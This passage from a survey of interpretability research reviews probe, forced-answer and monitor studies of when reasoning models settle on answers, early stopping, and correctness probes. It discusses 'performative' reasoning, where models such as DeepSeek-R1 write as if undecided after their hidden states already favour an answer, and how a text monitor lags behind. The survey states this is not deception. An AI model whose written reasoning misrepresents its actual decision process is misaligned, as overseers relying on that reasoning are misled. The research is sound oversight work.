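On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer far better than chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model writes as though it were undecided although its hidden states already give a confident answer. One example was a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate hardly changed.

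*Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, adds that "performative" doesn't imply deception. Training rewarded R1 mainly for correct answers, so little in its training pushed it to state its answer early or to stop once it had one.

To put a number on the lag, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy along the chain and compared the slopes:

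performativity rate = |ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|

Here Δ is the slope of the accuracy curve, averaged over the chain. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 30% to 95%, the slopes are 0.20 and 0.65, and the rate is 0.45. A rate near 0 means that both gain accuracy at about the same pace.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
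| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how much the gap between the probe and the monitor closes, not how wide it is. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor, the rate would be 0, although the text would lag throughout. R1's rate of 0.012 therefore doesn't show on its own that its text kept up on GPQA-Diamond, but the accuracy curves do, because they start close together. GPT-OSS is less clear, since its rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones.

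The gap also depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Gemini could probably have predicted many of the MMLU answers from the questions alone. The monitor's score therefore measures when a preference first appears in the text, which may be long after a reader could have guessed the answer.

### Larger models settle earlier

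Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole chain, was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1 itself. They suggest that a larger model has already learned more of the answers, so the same question is easier for it and needs less reasoning.

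This explanation fits the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, but the models differ in training as well as size. R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, while the smaller models learned by imitation. The probes were also unreliable in some of the smaller models. In the 14B model, the probes for most layers failed to learn the task, which the researchers think may be a training problem rather than a property of the layers.

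### What backtracking reveals

When a model writes "wait" and reconsiders, the answer it favours internally may be changing, or it may only be writing in a style that training encouraged. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. These chains contained 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

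According to the study's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but this overstates a twofold difference. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, since harder questions would produce more doubt in the text and lower probe confidence even if no individual "wait" coincided with a change in the probe's reading.

The timing evidence is weaker still. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written change sometimes seemed to come before the shift. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. The timing is clear in some individual cases. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, R1 leaned towards the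 Python 2 answer until step 38, when its text mentioned the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's reading switched together. Across many chains, though, expressions of doubt are better at identifying uncertain responses than at identifying when an answer changes.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the single sentence at which the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They made each model answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of its reasoning.

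The step confidence pᵢ is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after sentence i. Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after all of it:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

They then sort the sentences into three stages. At or below τ, the model has no guess. Above τ, it has a final guess if the forced answer matches the one it gives after the full chain, and a mid-guess if it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

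i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

For example, a model might start with a confidence of 0.20. When forced to answer after each of the next five sentences, it gives 7, 12, 12, 18 and 18, with confidences of 0.25, 0.70, 0.35, 0.93 and 0.96. The threshold is 0.58, so the 12 after the second sentence, at 0.70, is a mid-guess, and the model has a final guess from the fourth sentence on. The boundary is also at the fourth sentence, where confidence rises the most, from 0.35 to 0.93.

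If the confidence in 12 had reached 0.90 before falling back, the largest jump would have been at the second sentence, and the boundary would have marked an answer that the model later dropped. The appendix defines pᵢ differently, as the probability of the first token of the final answer. That definition would avoid this problem, but pᵢ could then not show confident mid-guesses. The boundary does seem to have marked the final answer, because gpt-oss-20b already gave its final answer at that point in every AIME chain that the researchers kept for a later test.

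Every chain has a largest jump in confidence, just as every entropy curve has a largest drop, so the jump's size is more informative than its existence. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, the median ratio of the largest jump to the second largest was 4.6 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). For 30 random changes drawn from a normal distribution, that ratio is typically only about 1.3. At least for this model and benchmark, confidence usually rises abruptly, much as answer entropy fell abruptly in the experiments by Xu, He and colleagues.

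The choice of chains contributed to this result. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain for which the model was already right without reasoning, and every chain in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The second rule excluded chains in which the model never became confident or ended up wrong. The 4.6 figure therefore comes from 3,119 of the roughly 8,000 chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500.

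### Guesses along the way

Many gpt-oss-20b chains on MATH-500 went straight from no guess to the final guess. These chains averaged 306 tokens, compared with 688 for chains with at least one mid-guess. The same mid-guesses also often recurred in different chains for the same question. Scalena and colleagues compared pairs of these chains using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of guesses the two chains share divided by the number of different guesses across both. For example, chains with the guesses {12, 18, 24} and {12, 18} would score 0.67. The median score was 0.71.

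Scalena and colleagues interpret mid-guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises, which would make the reasoning before the boundary meaningful. A forced answer may instead be just the last number the model calculated. If a problem requires the area of a triangle before the volume of a prism, a model forced to answer after the first calculation may well give the area. Different chains for one problem tend to pass through the same intermediate results, so answering with the last number calculated would also produce a high similarity.

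### Damaging the numbers

If the answer has settled at the boundary, corrupting later sentences should affect it much less than corrupting earlier ones. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 by shifting a share of the numbers in the text up or down by 1 to 5. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, and when they changed numbers after the boundary, they kept the whole chain. In both cases, they then forced the model to answer.

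When 20% of the numbers were changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after. When 50% were changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it.

However, the two conditions aren't equal, because the model could still read an undamaged derivation of its answer when the damage came after the boundary, but not when it came before. Damaging the early numbers while keeping the later text would show whether the later steps can restore the answer. The 72% figure also counts against a strict reading of "epiphenomenal". If the later steps had no influence on the answer, damaging them would never change it, but heavy damage changed more than a quarter of the answers.

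### Does the question or the model matter more?

The commitment boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's chains, depending on the benchmark, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the boundary's position more than task difficulty does, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty.

Much of this disagreement comes from the studies' choice of questions. Boppana's strongest evidence comes from easy questions that a model can answer before it reasons, and Scalena's method discards those questions. Difficulty could therefore largely determine whether a model needs to reason at all, and model family could determine how the reasoning proceeds when it does. Each study also contains some evidence for the other's conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana's two models had performativity rates of 0.012 and 0.227, a large difference between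 families on the same questions. In Scalena's results, gpt-oss-20b's boundary differed by 25 percentage points between two benchmarks.

The boundary's relative position also depends on how long a model continues after settling. If two models settle after 50 sentences, but one stops at 75 and the other keeps checking until 300, their boundaries are at 67% and 17%. Gemma's early boundary may therefore reflect longer checking rather than a quicker decision. Reporting separate token counts for before and after the boundary would distinguish the two.

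Gemma's forced answers may also have contained some reasoning. Scalena and colleagues allowed up to 64 tokens for each answer, and Gemma sometimes wrote a calculation such as "21+56-7=70" where the answer should go. A model that can finish a sum within its forced answer will seem to have settled on an answer earlier than it did. These calculations also led to exclusions, because the researchers discarded chains in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. This happened in 57% of Gemma's chains on AIME 2025.

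The models still sounded undecided after the boundary, beginning sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before it. This is compatible with Boppana's finding that confident responses contain fewer changes of course, because Boppana compared whole responses and Scalena compared parts of the same response. A model may express more doubt on a hard question and keep expressing it after its answer has settled.

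### Answers that settle late

Addition produces a very different pattern. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at three stages of training: after training on example answers, after further training on preferred answers, and after reinforcement learning. Each version wrote out its reasoning for sums of four-digit and six-digit numbers. Dalton cut these chains after each heading, sentence or calculation and made all three versions answer from the partial chains, including those written by another version.

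Among chains that ended correctly, the accuracy of the forced answers was U-shaped. The models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, did much worse partway through, and recovered near the end. For example, a model may be able to answer 2,748 + 1,596 directly with 4,344, but after writing "8 + 6 = 14, carry 1", it may answer 14 because it has just computed that result. Dalton warns against concluding that the model has lost the answer, since the interruption itself may prompt the model to give a partial result.

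Dalton also used a stricter definition of commitment:

k* = min {k : the forced answer is correct at every cut from k onwards}

Under this definition, one wrong forced answer cancels all the correct ones before it. The share of chains that were committed was 0–18.8% halfway through the reasoning, 0–44.4% at 80% of the way through, and 40.0–84.4% at the end, depending on which version wrote the chain and which one answered. Chains whose last forced answer was wrong could never count as committed, which lowers all these figures.

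Applied to the same data, Scalena's method would discard every sum the model could do without reasoning and place a boundary at the largest jump in each remaining chain. Under Dalton's definition, by contrast, a brief disturbance late in the chain can delay commitment. The outcome distribution might show neither pattern and favour the correct sum throughout, as it favoured "even" in the parity count.

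Answers to word problems that a model can't solve without reasoning also settle gradually, at least on average. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports forced answers after each reasoning step for 200 GSM8K questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was 1.5% before any reasoning. Of the questions the models eventually got right, fewer than 5% had a correct forced answer after the first step. The gradual rise that followed is consistent with Scalena's sudden jumps, because averaging over many chains that jump at different points also produces a gradual rise.

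The answer also settled late in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), where Qwen3-8B read a conversation between several people and reasoned about whether an assistant should join in or stay silent. Linear probes on its hidden states predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the hidden states at those points were little more predictive than the prompt. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.976.

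That jump may be exaggerated. The last reading may be too high because the model has often written its conclusion by then, and the probe may simply detect it. The earlier readings may be too low because the probes read one position at a time, the approach that failed for R1 on MMLU. An attention probe might have found the decision sooner. The experiment also used only 196 examples and four positions, so it can't show where in the last quarter the change occurred. However, Mendi and Bent found a nearly perfect signal (0.997) at the end of the prompt in a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, so a linear probe can read this kind of decision when it is present at the probed position.

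Scalena's selection also leaves out chains that end in a wrong answer. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined such errors on multiple-choice questions about images. They scored the options at the start, the end and three points in between, and counted an answer as settled once it ranked first and stayed there at every later point. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the wrong answer had settled by the midpoint in 33.8% of errors. An option can also rank first by only a small margin. A quarter of the way through, the average probability was 0.285 for the wrong option and 0.266 for the correct one.

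How early an answer appears to settle therefore depends on the task, which chains are chosen and how settling is defined. What a probe detects at those early points is another question. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines it by distinguishing the final answer from whatever the model is about to write.

### Can the model stop early?

If the steps after an answer has settled are redundant, a model should be able to skip them without losing accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the attention probe's confidence was high enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a similar probe on MATH-500 to recognise the final-guess stage. They stopped gpt-oss-20b after the probe detected that stage one or more times in a row, then forced an answer. The last column gives accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy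 with full reasoning.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4 | 100.8 |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1 | 98.2 |
| Scalena and colleagues, one signal | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 39 | 89 |
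| Scalena and colleagues, five signals | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 26 | 98 |
| Scalena and colleagues, two signals | gpt-oss-20b, ZebraLogic | 6 | 89 |

The savings are largest on MMLU, where the models could often have answered without reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 could do without about a third of its tokens, which is better evidence that chains contain redundant steps even when the model needs to reason. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from probes that signalled too soon, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the steps after the true boundary were useful.

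Zhou and colleagues removed that uncertainty by using the correct answer to choose the best checkpoint at which to stop each chain. On MATH-500, this cut tokens by 39% for both the 1.5B and 7B models. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary in retrospect.

Practical stopping rules did much worse. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions on the 1.5B model's chains, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping once successive forced answers agreed used 42% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell to 65.5%. Checking a correct sum looks unnecessary in hindsight because the answer doesn't change, but the check still has value because its result could not have been known beforehand.

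Other methods reportedly save tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes one that detects steps repeating earlier conclusions, then verifies that it is safe to stop. It saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models and five benchmarks while preserving accuracy.

Saving tokens doesn't by itself show that a method has found the point at which each answer settles. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares a learned stopping rule with a fixed token budget for each task, over 15 combinations of model and task. The learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The learned rule did much better on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but the budget did much better on MMLU-Pro. Scalena's probe easily beat the simple baseline it was compared with, which cut every chain at the same fraction of its length. That baseline is weaker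 than a fixed budget because it cuts even short chains that would finish within the budget.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten stopping methods on five reasoning models and eight benchmarks, counting the tokens the methods themselves used. No method was consistently best, and the methods worked especially poorly on coding and factual questions. When the researchers stopped chains at random points, answers switched between right and wrong more often than they estimated random variation in the output would cause, so later reasoning was still changing some answers.

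Nguyen and colleagues also found signs that models continue to reason after a forced stop, working through equations or alternatives in the space meant for the answer. Stopping early therefore saves less computation than it appears to. The extra reasoning also affects the measurements, because a forced answer can be correct even if the model had not reached it when it was stopped.

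## Do hidden states say more about correctness as the reasoning proceeds?

Most of the probes in the last section predicted which answer a model would give, while correctness probes predict whether that answer will be right. They often work fairly well before the model has written any reasoning, and using later hidden states improves them less than one might expect. Much of what the probes detect early on is how hard the question is.

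### Predicting success without knowing the answer

As with Vera's probes, a correctness probe can succeed just by detecting which questions are hard, even if the hidden state contains no information about what the model will answer. A probe could also decode the model's eventual answer perfectly and still not predict whether it is right.

The forum study of Gemma-3 27B gave its probes a third task, picking the correct option out of two. Its linear probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens, and its non-linear probes did even worse. Knowing how difficult a question is doesn't help with this task, because option A was correct for half of the questions. This may partly explain why the linear probes did so much worse than the correctness probes below.

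Researchers train a correctness probe on hidden states labeled by whether the chain's final answer was right. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also uses two other labels: the share of continuations from a given point that end correctly, and the step after which every continuation fails. The share of correct continuations estimates what Zhou and colleagues call the verdict. Most studies use only the final answer because that label requires only one chain per question.

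### How far difficulty alone can go

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. It solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A random correct answer therefore comes from an easy problem 72.6% of the time, and a random wrong answer comes from a hard one 82.0% of the time. A classifier that knew only whether each problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of

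(0.726 + 0.820) / 2 ≈ 0.77

with ties counted as half. It would need no hidden states at all.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a general formula for this effect. If λ is the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which both are to the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

A classifier that uses only the problem gives both answers in a within-problem pair the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. But a study with one answer per problem has no such pairs, so λ is 0 and the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks problems.

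To test how well such a ranking can do, Bulut scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers by how often the model's other answers to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. The scores used neither the text nor the hidden states of the answer being predicted, but their AUROC was 0.873, as high as that of many published probes.

### From the prompt to the end of the chain

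In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes at successive points in the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be correct. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model, on algebra problems (AQuA), olympiad problems and Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12). They selected equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. The probe, a small neural network, read one hidden state at the latest token. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone.

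The table gives accuracy before any reasoning, after 90% of the chain, and at its end.

| Model | Problems | Probe (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | AQuA | 60.0 → 65.7 → 69.4 | 53.5 → 51.7 → 50.6 |
| Llama | Olympiad | 76.4 → 73.8 → 75.9 | 69.1 → 67.1 → 66.9 |
| Llama | Cn-k12 | 69.1 → 68.9 → 70.9 | 66.2 → 61.1 → 62.4 |
| Mistral | AQuA | 64.7 → 67.4 → 80.2 | 60.1 → 68.1 → 71.8 |
| Mistral | Olympiad | 71.8 → 75.5 → 75.9 | 68.8 → 68.6 → 69.6 |
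| Mistral | Cn-k12 | 67.1 → 67.6 → 71.4 | 65.5 → 67.8 → 68.5 |

Before the first word of reasoning, the probe beat BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each test set had 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so the smaller leads may be due to chance. Afzal and colleagues also seem to have picked the best layer by its accuracy on the same test questions, which would slightly inflate the probe's results.

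The probe then gained at most 5.7 points over the first 90% of the reasoning, and in two cases it got slightly worse. The largest gain came in the last tenth of Mistral's AQuA chains, where the model states its answer. By then, BERT had matched the probe. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral is wrong, it often writes that there must be a mistake in the question or its options, which a text classifier can easily learn to recognise.

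They also forced Llama to answer partway through its reasoning. On olympiad problems, where its probe did best, answers forced after 30% of the chain matched the final answer in only 21 of 100 cases. Llama's success was therefore fairly predictable at a point when it usually could not yet give its final answer. However, the instruction to stop was itself disruptive, since only 57 answers matched even after 99% of the chain.

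Afzal's group and David had their models always choose the most probable token. Apart from rounding differences, a model then writes the same chain every time, so the question determines whether it succeeds. Their probes can show whether success becomes easier to predict from the hidden states as the model reasons, but not whether one attempt at a question is going better than another.

### Four tokens into the chain

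David trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's last four hidden states at various points in the reasoning. After only four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. Next-token entropy and length together reached at most 0.59. David didn't compare the probe with a measure of difficulty, but did report its AUROC separately for the easy problems (0.77) and the hard ones (0.72). The probe had therefore picked up more than the distinction between easy and hard, though each group still contained two levels of difficulty and a mixture of topics.

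The overall AUROC declined later in the chain. David attributes this to easy problems finishing early, rather than to a loss of information in the hidden states. The same selection effect made accuracy seem to fall with length in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Only 566 of the 1,500 chains reached 512 tokens, and most of those were wrong answers to hard problems. Within each difficulty group, the probe did slightly better after 32 tokens (0.84 and 0.76) than after four. When David kept only the long chains, the early AUROC was still above 0.84.

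David stopped every chain at 512 tokens, so some of the wrong answers may just have been unfinished. Afzal's group used the same limit, and Llama's responses to olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so many probably reached the limit. The effect was large in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), where a small model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct 60.6% of the time with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. A probe trained on labels from the shorter limit would largely be predicting the length of the response.

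Bulut tested what a probe like David's detects, using 128 MATH problems with 256 sampled chains each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC across problems was 0.849, close to David's figure. Bulut then compared correct and wrong chains for the same problem in the 22 problems that had enough of both. The AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

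This is strong evidence that the early signal in that model mostly reflects problem difficulty. The finding doesn't fully explain David's results, because Bulut's AUROC across problems had fallen to 0.586 by the 16th token, while David's stayed around 0.8 for about a hundred tokens. The two studies used different models, and Bulut computed the hidden states with a 4-bit version of the model that had written the chains.

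Bulut also trained a probe on differences between chains for the same problem, and it reached at most 0.556. Three of the 22 problems accounted for most of the signal. In two of them, the failed chains were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

### Probes at intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again, so one chain can contain both wrong and correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the chains of six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct. Their probe predicted that correctness from the last hidden state of the piece. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on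 a set of logic questions.

Zhang and colleagues describe the probes as highly calibrated, with a calibration error below 0.1. Of their 24 combinations of model and dataset, 18 meet that description, and the other six had errors between 0.10 and 0.14. The calibration did not always carry over to harder problems. The Llama-8B probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. A probe can also be well calibrated without any information about individual answers. If 77% of answers are correct, a probe that always gives a probability of 77% is perfectly calibrated.

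Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on earlier paragraphs to predict whether the next answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the piece, 69% halfway, and 74% at 95%, and it peaked at 79% when the model had written the answer. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about correctness before the answer is complete. But about 77% of this model's answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting a correct answer would have been more accurate than the probe until almost the end.

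AUROC, which doesn't reward that strategy, also rose towards the answer. This is reasonable evidence that the hidden states become more informative about correctness within each attempt. Without a baseline for difficulty, though, it doesn't show how much they add to what can be predicted from the question alone. Bulut predicts that such a baseline would shrink these results substantially, but hasn't tested this.

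A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes short chains, did much worse than one on the Llama model trained to write long ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains improves a model's ability to check itself. However, the short-chain model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the long-chain probe. By the end of a long chain, the model may also have checked its answer several times in writing, and the probe can use the results.

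### A jump when the answer stabilises

Ge, Liu and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?*, probed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the start of every paragraph in its solutions to 500 MATH problems. They labelled a step correct if the model's answer at that step matched the reference answer.

Ge and colleagues compared classifiers trained on hidden states with classifiers trained on token probabilities. When each received ten numbers as input, the AUROC was 0.853 for hidden states and 0.716 for token probabilities. A small neural network that used the whole hidden state reached 0.983. The hidden states therefore contain more than the model's confidence in its next word. But they didn't test a classifier that uses the text, which often already contains the answer by the time a step counts as correct.

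They also looked at the step where the answer stabilises, which they define as the earliest step after which at least half of the remaining steps are correct. Across 264 problems, the probe's average output rose from 0.113 just before this step to 0.564 at the step itself, while the probability of the most likely token hardly changed (from 0.875 to 0.855).

The jump adds little evidence beyond the AUROC. In Ge and colleagues' examples, the current answer has just become correct at the stabilising step, so the probe's training label changes from 0 to 1 there and any accurate probe would jump. They also appear to have measured the jump on the problems they trained the probe on. Their results therefore show that a correct answer is detectable in the hidden states once the model has reached it, but not that the model had the answer earlier.

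### Moving a hidden state into another run

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used activation patching on GSM8K to test whether a hidden state contains enough information to solve the problem. Correctness probes can't show this. They told a model to give only the final number, replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token with one from a chain of thought the model had written for the same question, and let the model continue.

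Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the original chain had led to a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

The "at least one" criterion is generous, because a chain of 200 tokens offers more than 3,000 combinations of token and layer, and Mehrafarin and colleagues tried them all. As a control, they replaced patches that had worked with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of these still led to the correct answer. The content of a patch therefore matters, but if a fifth of random vectors work at those positions, a search through thousands of random vectors, which they didn't run, would probably solve many problems too.

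The patched model also often reasoned when instructed to give only a number. When it wrote a full chain, it was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only an answer. In one problem, Imma feeds her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model must find how long 720 grams will last. The original chain left out the number of cats and answered 6 days. A patch from the word "need", at position 13 in that chain, made the model work through the problem again and reach the correct answer, 2 days. The patch probably worked by switching the model into reasoning step by step, rather than by supplying a solution already present in that state.

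The effect of position supports this explanation. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6% of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0%, the opposite of what we would expect if hidden states accumulated the solution. When the model had little room to reason, with fewer than 25 tokens left to write after the patch, patches from the last quarter worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 positions.

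Successful patches were also more common in chains that had ended correctly. This could be another effect of difficulty, because almost any patch is more likely to succeed on an easy problem. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), found that a linear probe can predict from a single state whether patching it in will work. Comparing patching with an equal number of newly sampled chains would show whether these states contain anything another attempt wouldn't supply.

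### Two answers to the same question

The clearest evidence that early reasoning adds information comes from Kirin, who studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model from the looped Ouro family. The task was to decide whether statements followed from a list of facts and rules. Kirin probed the hidden states up to the 48th token of reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

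In the first experiment, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin then ran 1,164 new questions and added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline rose to 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the pre-reasoning state raised the baseline to 0.709. Adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens then raised it to 0.758, a gain of 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.089).

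Kirin compared correct and wrong answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain its results. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, but a simple classifier that counted words in the same text did just as well, at 75%. The probe worked mainly when the wrong answer came sooner than the correct one (76%, compared with 52% for other pairs), so it may have detected how soon the model answered. On GSM8K, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

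In models of up to 70 billion parameters, tested mostly on mathematics, hidden states predict correctness better around the point where the model writes an answer than they do earlier, and better than token probabilities do. The evidence that their predictions also improve before the model reaches its answer is much weaker. The one direct test found a gain of about 0.05 in AUROC over a baseline that included the question and the pre-reasoning state, in a small model on a single logic task. Researchers have not shown that such a gain exceeds what a good classifier could get from the written reasoning.

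## Does a readable answer mean that a decision has been made?

When a probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answer long before its text gave one away, Boppana and colleagues concluded that the model already had a confident answer. Many studies reason this way, but a readable answer shows that a model has decided only if four other things are true:

1. The probe found the answer in the hidden state and did not just memorise its training labels.
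2. The hidden state predicts the answer better than the wording of the question does.
3. The probe reads the final answer, not something that often coincides with it, such as the next word the model will write.
4. The model uses what the probe reads to produce its answer.

Probes ran into most of these problems before reasoning models existed, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews them.

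### Has the probe memorised its labels?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for memorisation by giving probes meaningless labels. In the real task, the probe tagged words as nouns, verbs and so on, using hidden states from ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

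A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have learned almost any labelling. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or spurious features. Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing.

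Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose Alice knows the correct labels and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice sends him the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length of the message in bits is

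L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels ∣ hidden states)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a simple rule connects the states to the labels, the probe learns it early and the message is short.

Comparing message lengths instead of accuracies can reverse a misleading result. In ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. One layer up, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96. Without the hidden states, sending either set would take more than 5,000 kilobits.

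Random labels aren't a perfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests had suggested otherwise. Even random tags may be easy to recover because hidden states identify individual words.

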